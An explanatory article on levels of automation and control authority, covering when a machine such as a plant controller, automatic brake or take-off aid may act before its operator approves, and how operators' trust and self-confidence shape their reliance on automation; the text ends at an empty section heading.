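# Levels of automation and control authority: when a machine may act first and inform the operator afterwards

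## What do the levels of automation say about who decides and who acts?

A level of automation is a step on a scale of how a person and a machine divide deciding and acting. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine choosing and acting while ignoring the person. Engineers drew up the best-known scale in the 1970s for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and researchers have since applied it to power stations, aircraft and cars. Most of the practical argument is about the middle of the scale, where the question is whether a machine must wait for permission from its operator (the person who supervises it and may take over) or may act first and inform the operator afterwards.

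Suppose a pipe starts to leak in a chemical plant. The control computer detects a drop in pressure and identifies a valve that would stop the leak if closed. Under *ask first*, the computer proposes closing the valve but leaves it open until the operator approves. Under a *veto window*, the computer starts a countdown of, say, ten seconds, then closes the valve unless the operator has pressed a stop button. Under *announce and act*, the computer displays a message that the valve is closing as it closes it. Under *act and report*, the computer closes the valve first and displays the message afterwards.

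If the operator is at the desk and agrees with the computer, all four arrangements have the same result, within seconds of each other. If nobody is at the desk, the pipe keeps leaking under ask first, while the other three arrangements stop the leak. If the pipe is sound and the operator knows that the pressure sensor is broken, ask first prevents a needless shutdown. A veto window also prevents it if the operator is quick enough, but under announce and act or act and report the operator can only deal with the consequences afterwards. Ask first is also called *management by consent*. *Management by exception* covers any arrangement in which the machine may start actions on its own and the human steps in only when something seems wrong, so it includes the other three.

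All four are forms of supervisory control, in which a human sets the goals, a computer carries them out through its own sensors and actuators, and the human watches and steps in when necessary. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) uses the American engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the supervisor's work into five phases: planning what to do, teaching the computer what it needs for the job, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues that a human is needed on site because designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime, and somebody has to deal with the ones they missed. The leaking pipe falls in the monitoring and intervening phases, where the computer may have a remedy ready before the supervisor has noticed anything.

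### The ten-step scale

The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT technical report on remotely controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. A fully autonomous undersea robot was beyond the technology of the time, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to get part of the benefit while keeping a human in charge. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they also wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The scale appears below in the condensed form reproduced in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), with one later insertion.

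| Level | What the machine does | Arrangement | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything | | Human |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | | Human |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | | Human |
| 4 | Suggests one action | | Human |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Ask first | Human |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window | Machine, unless the human stops it in time |
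| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do and does it at once | Announce and act | Machine |
| 7 | Acts, and must then inform the human | Act and report | Machine |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | | Machine |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the machine so decides | | Machine |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | | Machine |

Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5 for emergencies in which the operator has no time to veto an action but an unexplained action would startle them.

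The 1978 table was more detailed than the list usually cited. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that it ran to three pages and showed the human's and the computer's actions side by side, with arrows between them. It used a few elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which in the plant would mean operating one valve rather than running the whole works.

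Condensing the wording also changed the meaning in places. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the condensed version, the human has only "a restricted time to veto". A ten-second countdown on the leaking pipe meets the condensed description, but it meets the original only if ten seconds is enough to read the message, check the gauge and decide. Other lists differ too. On the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, the computer at level 3 ranks the alternatives, whereas in Inagaki's list it narrows them to a few, so the operator does not see the rest. Anyone who reads that a system operates at level 6 should therefore check which list is being used.

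Control authority, the right to decide on an action and have that decision prevail, passes from the human to the machine between levels 5 and 6. Inagaki points out that designs at level 6 and above break with the principle of human-centred automation, which requires that the human always have final authority. In practice, the shift changes what happens when the operator does not respond, so that the valve, which would stay open at level 5, closes at level 6.

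A veto is of little use to a pilot who has lost consciousness, or to a plant controller with forty alarms sounding, and these are the cases that make level 6 attractive. The argument for moving the line a little higher, between 6 and 6.5, is that an operator with a veto can still stop anything, but this holds only for an alert operator with time to think. Inagaki's own example of level 6 is a system in combat aircraft that prevents collisions with the ground. It gives a "pull-up" warning and does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot does not respond, it takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

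The machine gains little power to act beyond level 7. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the machine tells the human afterwards, and no level specifies whether the human can undo the action. The scale therefore mixes permission to act with the duty to inform, which is one of several objections critics raise.

Inagaki describes a study with Furukawa and Niwa that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a more serious case than the leaking pipe, the rupture of a steam generator tube in a nuclear power station. Part of the emergency procedure is to shut off the coolant flow at a particular pipe, which involves a series of small tasks such as sending the command, moving the valve and checking its state. The researchers modelled these as a network of human and machine tasks, then simulated it under various assumptions about how reliable the human and the automation were. Level 6 gave the shortest expected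 completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

The study used no real operators, and its software calculated workload from a theory of how tasks compete for a person's mental resources. It is therefore good evidence that the best level for speed can differ from the best level for workload, but it did not test how people would react to a valve that closes by itself. Inagaki warns that level 7 and above can save time and reduce workload, but can also surprise the operator or leave the operator less aware of the situation.

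### Four functions, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) identifies four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had presented a similar model, but it treated acquiring and integrating information as one dimension. It applied a ten-level scale to the choice of action.

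The level of automation can differ widely between functions within one system, as it does in TCAS, which helps airliners avoid mid-air collisions. TCAS acquires information by interrogating nearby aircraft by radio and decoding their position and altitude from the replies. It analyses that information by testing range and altitude to establish whether any of the aircraft is a threat. The pilots need do nothing in either function. When there is a threat, TCAS selects a climb or a descent, coordinates the choice with the other aircraft if that also has TCAS, and issues it to the pilots as an advisory. The pilots should respond within five seconds, but they may disregard the advisory if they are sure it is wrong. In the form Inagaki describes, TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself. Inagaki therefore puts it at level 4 both for choosing an action and for carrying it out.

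Pilots can act against a TCAS advisory, but doing so can be dangerous. In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany. One followed its advisory to descend, while the other descended despite an advisory to climb.

Automation of the early functions also affects how much an operator's approval means. A plant controller who approves the closing of a valve usually relies on readings selected by the computer and on its diagnosis. Some of this filtering is deliberate and sensible. If an engine catches fire during take-off, an airliner's fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. But filtering can also leave the human with little control over a decision that is formally theirs. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the computer filters the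 options and the human has no other way to learn what they are. An operator at level 5 can always refuse, but may have no independent grounds for doing so.

### Sharing and trading control

A human and a machine can *share* a function, working on it at the same time, or take turns at it. Inagaki gives examples of sharing from cars. Power steering extends what the driver's arms can do. A lane-keeping system relieves the driver of some effort by adding torque to the steering. When the driver steers and the computer holds the speed, they partition the task into complementary parts.

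In *trading*, one party has the whole function and later passes it to the other. Airline pilots trade control several times in an ordinary flight. They usually handle both sideways and vertical navigation during take-off, may give vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

The arrangements for the leaking pipe are all ways of trading control, because either the operator or the computer controls the valve at any given moment. Someone or something must decide when control changes hands and who receives it, and that decision has its own level of automation. Under what researchers call executive logic, the computer prepares the handover and the human approves it, which is level 5. Under emergency logic, the automation takes over without human initiation or intervention, which is level 7 or higher. The Aegis combat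 system for ships has a mode of each kind. In one, weapon delivery is automatic except that the operator has to press the fire button. In the other, the ship's defences act without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a human to complete the steps.

### Trust, self-confidence, acceptance and situation awareness

A designer can specify a level of automation on paper, but how operators respond to it has to be tested. The experiments measure several things that people often confuse in ordinary speech. *Trust* is the operator's judgement of how far to rely on the automation in a given task. *Self-confidence* is the operator's judgement of how well they could do that task by hand. *Acceptance* is the operator's willingness to have and use the system as designed. *Situation awareness* is more knowledge than opinion, and consists of noticing what is happening, understanding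 why, and foreseeing what comes next.

An operator's trust in a machine can change without a change in their self-confidence, and vice versa. For example, a controller who has just mishandled a valve may let the computer operate the next one without trusting the computer any more than before. Roy and colleagues studied people operating a simulated crane who had to choose between continuing with the automation and taking over manually. According to Hornbæk's summary in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, the choice depended both on how accurate the users thought the automation was and on how easy they found the task themselves.

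Acceptance can differ from trust because it depends on what the machine is allowed to do as well as how competent it is. A controller may be certain that the computer will close the right valve and still object to it doing so without being asked, perhaps because the controller will have to answer for the shutdown. A controller with modest trust in the computer might still accept it if it only makes suggestions.

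Situation awareness can fall while trust is high, and it can fall because the automation is handling a problem. Inagaki cites a Boeing 747 that was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985 when its rightmost engine failed. The aircraft began to yaw, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing. No display clearly showed the pilots how much the autopilot was compensating, and they were focused on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and the captain regained control only at 9,500 feet.

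Researchers became interested in intermediate levels of automation partly as a remedy for this kind of detachment, because these levels keep the operator involved in the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared a range of levels in a dynamic control task. When the machine made the decisions, the operators' workload fell and their situation awareness rose, but performance improved only slightly.

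## When is it safer for the machine to act before it is told to?

The traditional answer in aviation is almost never. Under the principle of human-centred automation, the operator keeps final authority over the machine at all times, so designers should not go above the level of automation at which the machine asks before acting. Inagaki traces the principle to the American researchers David Woods and Charles Billings. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, Billings (1991) derives his other rules from the rule that the human operator must be in command. To command, a pilot must be involved in the flight, and so needs information about it and must be able to monitor the automation, which must therefore behave predictably.

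The best reason for the rule is that things go wrong in ways nobody planned for. Billings cites the catastrophic engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 and the fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines 737 over Hawaii. Automation can also fail, and Billings expected flight-critical digital computers to fail at unpredictable times and in unpredicted ways. Humans can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and work by analogy when no past case fits. Billings thought the computers of 1991 could handle new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains.

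Responsibility is the other main reason not to let a machine overrule the pilot. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because the pilot is ultimately responsible for the flight. If a machine could overrule the pilot, the pilot would still have to answer for the result.

Some machines have had too much authority. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, attribute two fatal accidents to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of an automatic system called MCAS. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft's pitch behavior and the feel of its control column match those of the previous 737. The accidents show what can happen when a machine acts wrongly and the crew cannot stop it. MCAS was not designed to rescue a pilot who had failed to respond, so the accidents do not prove that a machine should never do so.

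Billings held the principle less rigidly than its short form suggests, accepting that automation might take command in situations defined beforehand if the pilot could easily override it. He also wrote that designers must automate any task so time-critical that humans may be unable to perform it effectively. He expected engineers to propose that systems for avoiding terrain, traffic and wind shear should act independently, and left open whether regulators should permit it. He and Inagaki therefore disagree mostly about how many such situations there are and whether the pilot must always be able to override the machine.

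### Authority that changes with the situation

Inagaki's alternative is *situation-adaptive autonomy*, in which the level of automation changes with circumstances and, when time is critical, the machine may have the authority to decide. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) call this arrangement necessary for safety but add that it is not obvious whether people will accept it.

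Much of the case for letting a machine act first rests on a point the engineer William Rouse made in 1988. When people most need a machine's help, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". If they had enough spare attention to instruct and monitor the machine, they could probably do the task themselves. A plant controller facing one alarm has time to read and approve a proposal, but a controller facing forty needs help far more and has less time to ask for it. Rouse concluded that the machine would sometimes have to start helping without being asked.

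Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, compares ask first to an office in a crisis. Capable staff analyse the problem and bring the manager good proposals, but they won't act without an instruction. The manager approves one proposal after another, cannot keep up, and ends up wanting to shout that people who know what to do should get on with it. The comparison makes the computer look a little more capable than it is, since good staff usually know when a problem is beyond them. But it shows that ask first can fail even when the human and the machine are both competent, because every decision has to pass through one person.

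Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, also question the argument from responsibility. They doubt that it is wise to blame operators merely because they held all the authority, if an emergency left them almost no time to decide and act.

Inagaki's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The flight was late, and the pilots accepted a controller's offer of a more direct landing. This left them too high, so they extended the speed brakes to descend faster. They also entered a wrong command into the flight computer and lost track of where they were, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains while still descending. When the ground-proximity system sounded its "Pull Up" warning, the pilot immediately pulled back on the control column and applied maximum thrust. But nobody retracted the speed brakes, and the aircraft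 hit a mountain.

Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the speed brakes could have prevented the crash, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. The machine would have completed what the pilot was already trying to do, without overruling the pilot. From this he argues that a machine may take a life-saving action without an instruction at the time, if the operator has approved such actions beforehand.

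Approval in advance is an attractive compromise because the operator still consents, but with time to think. It works best for cases like Cali, where the contradiction is easy to describe and retracting the speedbrakes wrongly would do little harm. Operators cannot approve a response in advance to a failure that nobody foresaw, and such failures were a large part of Billings's case for human authority.

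### How much time the operator has

The time available varies a great deal between warnings. The figures below come from Inagaki's comparisons of aircraft and cars.

| Warning | Time available | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity caution | 40–60 seconds before a possible conflict with terrain | Airline pilot |
| Ground-proximity warning | 20–30 seconds | Airline pilot |
| TCAS collision advisory | 15–35 seconds to the closest approach; the pilot should respond within 5 | Airline pilot |
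| Car collision warning | A few seconds | Driver, usually without specialist training |
| Engine failure during the take-off run | 1–2 seconds to recognise it, decide, and start to stop | Airline pilot |

A system that only warns can work well when a trained pilot has twenty seconds to pull up, but a driver may have only two seconds and much less training. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes someone driving fast on a dark night when the car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing and wonders whether it is a false alarm. If the driver slows down anyway, the computer has no reason to intervene, but if the driver spends the remaining time looking for the obstacle, only automatic braking is likely to help.

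A long emergency can also leave operators too little time for each decision. Niwa, Terabe and Washio (1999), in *Autonomous Recovery Execution in Nuclear Power Plant by the Agent*, argue that operators under strong time pressure can hardly make optimal decisions once a plant's critical parameters are out of range. They suggest recovery actions may need to be automated, and they tested a system that does this in a numerical simulation.

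### A simple calculation

Besides time, the safer choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much harm a needless action would do. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration.

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is true, and *q* the chance that the human's approval comes too late. *L* is the loss if nobody acts in time on a true alarm, and *C* is the loss from acting on a false one. Assume the human always refuses false alarms, and the action always works if it comes in time.

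| | Alarm is true | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Lose *L* if approval is late | Lose nothing |
| Act first | Lose nothing | Lose *C* |

The expected loss is *p·q·L* under ask first and (1 − *p*)·*C* if the machine acts first. Acting first is therefore better when

*p·q·L* > (1 − *p*)·*C*.

Suppose that 90% of alarms are true, approval comes too late 30% of the time, a late response to a true alarm causes a loss of 100, and a needless action causes a loss of 5. The expected loss per alarm is 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27 for asking first and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for acting first, so the machine should act first. If only 10% of alarms are true, approval is late 5% of the time, a late response still causes a loss of 100, and a needless action causes a loss of 20, then asking first has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 × 20 = 18 for acting first, and the machine should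 wait for approval.

Rearranging the inequality shows that acting first is safer when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *q·L*), which is about 14% in the first case and 80% in the second. Acting first can therefore be safer even if the machine is wrong most of the time, provided that its mistakes do little harm and the human is often too slow.

It is easy to overestimate *p*, the share of alarms that are true rather than the share of dangers that the sensor catches. A detector might catch 99% of leaks and raise a false alarm in 1% of its checks on sound pipes. If one check in a thousand involves a real leak, only about 9% of the alarms are true. At that level, with the other numbers from the first case, asking first is the better choice.

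The calculation leaves out operators' mistakes in approving some false alarms and refusing some true ones, both of which make asking first look worse. It also leaves out the chance that the machine's action fails or causes a new problem that the operator does not understand, which counts against acting first. The numbers can change too. A clearer display might make approval faster, while an operator who expects the machine to act may stop checking. Finally, the calculation omits the effect of needless actions on trust and the possibility that the operator could stop or reverse the action.

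### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Inagaki and Sheridan analyse such a choice for cars, with a computer that may misjudge both the traffic and the driver. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If the computer judges the traffic unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two judgements are independent.

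When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of avoiding an accident are:

- With a warning: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)
- With automatic braking: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking)

A warning differs from automatic braking only in that it relies on the driver's response, so automatic braking can never do worse in preventing these accidents. In a hypothetical example, if the computer makes each judgement correctly 95% of the time and the driver responds properly to 80% of warnings, a warning prevents about 72% of these accidents and automatic braking about 90%.

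When the traffic is safe, automatic braking can do more harm than a warning. False warnings and false braking are equally likely because both come from the same misjudgement. A false warning may annoy drivers and make them distrust the system, but sudden braking on a clear road could cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. If the computer brakes when the driver is already braking, the driver may just feel the car slow a bit harder than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan think this would be rare, since a modern car can easily detect whether the driver is braking.

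The computer could reduce false alarms by collecting information for longer before it judges the situation, but this makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to react. Automatic braking does not have to leave time for a human reaction, so a designer can let the computer wait longer and be surer before it acts. This advantage over warning disappears if the computer waits until the brakes can no longer stop the car in time.

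A second case is a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming from behind. The computer may infer the driver's intention from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. It can then warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, even with imperfect sensors, because it works whether or not the driver gives up the lane change. But if the computer is wrong about the traffic, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection lets the driver push through the resistance.

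Errors are also harder to avoid here than in the braking case, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention early and no single threshold for danger will suit drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer made no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

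Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take authority is effective and indispensable for avoiding accidents of these kinds. Their equations support the claim that it is effective. Whether it is indispensable also depends on how often the machine intervenes wrongly and how much harm that does, which they describe but do not quantify. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic also poses a legal difficulty, because it requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan note that automatic intervention is not permissible if the human must always be in control.

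### The rejected take-off

Inagaki's model of an engine failure during take-off includes the consequences of mistakes and shows how the right answer can change within seconds. Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, but if the aircraft has reached V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

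The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to apply it. In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating during a low-speed rejected take-off because of an urge to diagnose the fault first. Inagaki notes that inappropriate rejected take-offs end in overruns every year.

The model starts when an engine-failure alert appears, and proceeds as follows:

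1. The alert may be true or false, because the sensor is imperfect.
2. The pilot may judge the alert correctly, misjudge it, or hesitate because the evidence is unclear. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.
3. A wrong or late decision has a cost, which depends on the situation.
4. Weighting each cost by its probability, given that the alert has appeared, produces an expected loss for each way of assigning authority. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest expected loss.

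Inagaki proved that authority should sometimes belong to the pilot and sometimes to the computer. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

At low speed, the pilot has time to catch a false alert and still has room to stop. Near V1, a brief hesitation can take the aircraft past the speed at which it should stop, so a pilot who correctly decides to stop may do so too late. The proof concerns the model, however, and the exact speed at which authority should pass from pilot to machine depends on the assumed error rates and costs. An airline would need good estimates of both before it could use the result.

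A less drastic solution is to give the pilot better information. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot has to interpret the message. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and found it more effective than the conventional caution. The machine recommends the action, but the pilot keeps the authority to take it.

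Advice to abort may be correct when it appears and dangerous a second later, and Inagaki and colleagues argue that this may affect both trust in the automation and self-confidence. They proposed a display that shows how briefly the advice is valid. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki describes another experiment by the same three researchers, in which decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when human and machine traded authority. The display helps, but there is still a case for letting the computer decide near V1.

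### Alarms that nobody can check in time

Suppose the pilot does keep authority but cannot tell whether an alarm is true. Inagaki compares a *trustful policy*, which treats an unverified alarm as true, with a *distrustful policy*, which treats it as false. He and Raja Parasuraman analyzed three aircraft alarms and reached a different answer for each about which policy is safer.

The pilot should trust a ground-proximity "Pull Up" warning, because a needless climb costs the airline some money, while continuing the descent may fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot should distrust an engine-failure alert during the take-off run, because by the time the pilot has tried and failed to verify it, the aircraft may be about to pass V1. Airlines already followed both policies when Inagaki wrote in 2001.

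It is harder to decide whether the machine should act first on a TCAS advisory. Ignoring a true advisory risks a collision, but following a false one takes the aircraft off its assigned route. In busy airspace, the pilot must then avoid all the surrounding traffic, and controllers cannot quickly put the aircraft back on its route. Inagaki left this case open for further study.

These results apply to machines as well as pilots, because a machine that acts on every alarm automatically follows the trustful policy. That makes sense for terrain alarms but could be disastrous during a take-off run. A history of false alarms can also push people towards the wrong policy. The first ground-proximity systems, in the 1970s, gave so many false alarms that some crews ignored the systems and some airlines chose not to buy them. Inagaki reports that airlines flying aircraft without the system made up a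 few per cent of the world's airlines but had about 30% of the accidents in which crews unknowingly flew a sound aircraft into the ground or water. Those airlines may have differed in other ways, so the figure does not measure the system's benefit precisely.

### Speed and workload in a nuclear emergency

An emergency procedure in a power station may involve many small decisions. In the steam-generator simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, the full procedure has seven steps, each with several substeps. Level 6 was fastest and level 7 was least demanding for the operator. The simulation is useful here because it included mistakes by both the operator and the machine.

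A veto window was faster on average than acting and reporting, possibly because an operator who stops a wrong action early saves the time needed to correct it. The result may also depend on how the researchers modelled the tasks. Their measures of workload included the peak, the average, the total over the operation and the time spent above a threshold.

Inagaki's two accounts of the study differ on which level was best for workload. *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reports level 7, whereas the 2001 article reports level 6. Both report that level 6 was fastest, so the evidence for letting the machine act without waiting for approval is firmer than the evidence for any particular level that allows it.

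### What should trigger a transfer?

A system that shifts authority with the situation must detect when the situation changes. Inagaki divides the methods for doing this into those that respond to critical events, those that measure the operator's state or performance, and those that use a model of the operator.

A critical event is the simplest trigger. For example, the computer takes over the valve if the pressure drops below a set value. The designer needs a clear definition of the event and a reliable way to detect it, but does not need to know what the operator is thinking. The weakness is that this trigger does not account for differences between operators, and the same event may overwhelm one and barely trouble another.

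Like the executive and emergency logics, an automated display logic responds to critical events. The computer takes over the less important display tasks so that the operator can concentrate on the critical ones. Inagaki places this logic at level 7 or higher because the computer decides which tasks are less important.

The Aegis ship-defence system offers several of these arrangements in one machine. Inagaki's description of it comes from *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). A small set of rules determines how Aegis operates in combat. Besides the two modes described earlier, it has a manual mode in which the operator controls everything. The case for the fully automatic mode is the same as for automatic braking, although a needless missile launch could do far more harm than a needless stop.

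Automation that relies on measurements can adapt to the individual operator. A computer might track heart rate, pupil size or task performance, and take over some work when the load becomes too high. It can also give work back, as in one of Inagaki's examples, where a lane-keeping system detects from the steering torque that the driver has not steered actively for a while and returns the task in the hope of restoring attention. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* supports transfers in both directions, on the grounds that too little work can be as disastrous as too much.

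Measurement has practical problems, though. Some operators will dislike constant monitoring, and sensors may be expensive or react to trivial fluctuations. A more serious problem in emergencies is that an overload shows up in performance only after it has begun. Frequent switching can also do harm. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

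Another approach is to use models to predict the overload. One type compares the operator's actions with known procedures and plans, and flags actions that fit none of them as possible errors. Another estimates whether two tasks compete for the same mental resources, as two verbal tasks would. Kaber and Riley (1999) used worsening performance on a secondary task as an early sign that someone needed help with the main one. A good model could give the machine more warning than measurement would, but it is difficult to build one that fits a particular operator.

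In a fast emergency, a critical event is usually the most practical trigger, because it requires neither a measurement period nor an accurate model of the operator. But every trigger creates some extra work. Inagaki acknowledges that if the computer decides when to take over, operators may have to watch it carefully in case it decides wrongly. They may also confuse two similar conditions, expect a takeover that does not happen, or be surprised by one.

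### Experiments on who should start the automation

Several laboratory studies compared automation that people switch on themselves with automation that the computer starts. Participants typically did several tasks at once, such as managing resources, monitoring a system and keeping a moving target aligned.

Some results favour letting the human decide when to automate. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) compared fully manual work, automatic tracking, and tracking that participants could automate when they chose. Participants managed resources more efficiently when they made the choice themselves. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) compared executive with emergency logic and found a slight cost to performance when the computer started the automation.

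Other results favour letting the computer choose. Harris and colleagues (1994) found that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

This is roughly what Rouse's argument predicts. People can judge when they want help with a steady workload, but they are less reliable when they are tired or the work suddenly increases. However, the participants were doing routine laboratory tasks in which switching help on or off needlessly did little harm. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether people will ask for help in time than of how much authority a machine should have over a valve, a brake or a missile.

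## How do trust and self-confidence shape who is given control?

Operators who can choose between automation and manual control tend to use the automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to work by hand when their self-confidence is higher. A plant controller who rates the computer's handling of a valve at 8 out of 10 and their own at 5 will probably leave the valve to the computer. A colleague who rates the computer at 8 but themselves at 9 probably won't. An expert may therefore not use a machine even after being shown that it works well.

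Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviews several findings that fit this rule. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. But such self-confidence may be misplaced. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour, which performed exactly as well as they did.

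### The pasteurization plant

The rule comes from experiments that John D. Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid enough to make it safe without spoiling it. The plant had three automatic controllers, including one for a pump. Operators could leave each controller on or do its job themselves by entering commands.

Lee (1992) describes four of these experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Over a series of trials, the plant developed both brief and continuous faults. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with how much the operators used each controller.

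In the first experiment, both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray described this pattern with an equation they called a trust transfer function. According to Lee and See, a single fault has its largest effect immediately, then the effect fades exponentially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault lowers an operator's trust by four points and the operator regains a quarter of the remaining loss on each good trial. Trust is still down 3 points after one trial, 2.25 after two and about 1.3 after four. With a continuous fault, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

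How far trust falls after a failure also depends on the circumstances. In a memory experiment with 75 people, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that a wrong recommendation from a decision aid reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong. It reduced trust marginally more when the person had found the right answer unaided.

Trust in the plant's automation did not fully recover when its reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this may be partly because an operator who has switched a pump to manual can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Operators who distrust the automation use it less, so they see less of the evidence that might restore their trust. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to use the automation all the time and another never to use it.

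A fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Operators monitored distrusted controllers more often than the others.

Operators were much better at abandoning faulty automation than at accepting its help. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined the events before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic. Most continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Both options took the same number of keystrokes, so effort does not explain the difference. This supports Rouse's worry that people may not ask for a machine's help when they most need it.

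### Inertia and individual bias

Lee's second experiment tested how well the ratings explained the use of the automation over time. The resulting model included two other influences.

*Inertia* is the tendency to carry on as before. An operator who used the automatic pump for most of the last trial will probably use it for most of the next, even if a fault has just lowered their trust. *Individual bias* is a person's steady preference for automatic or manual control, so two operators can give identical ratings of trust and self-confidence and still use the automation to different degrees. In Lee's third experiment, these biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

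A simplified version of such a model, leaving out random variation, is:

*Uₜ = a·Uₜ₋₁ + b·(Tₜ − Sₜ) + c*

Here *Uₜ* is the percentage of trial *t* that the operator spends in automatic control, *T* is trust, *S* is self-confidence, *a* is inertia, *b* is the effect of the difference between trust and self-confidence, and *c* is individual bias.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* = 0.5, *b* = 5 and *c* = 35. If an operator's trust exceeds their self-confidence by 2 points, their use of automation settles at 90%. A fault then reduces trust to 4 points below self-confidence. Use falls to 60%, 45% and about 38% over the next three trials, and would eventually settle at 30%. An operator who likes automation less, with a *c* of 20, would have settled at 60% before the fault, given the same ratings. The rule describes a tendency because the operator doesn't simply switch from always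 using the automation to never using it.

Lee's fitted model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. That is a good fit for human behaviour, but inertia and bias account for some of it. If people mostly repeat their choices, a model that includes their last choice will predict the next one fairly well even if trust has little influence. The third experiment is reassuring on this point because the model also described operators' behaviour under different faults. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) later modelled operators as deciding repeatedly between automatic and manual control, with a preference for each that changes over time.

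### Four bases of trust

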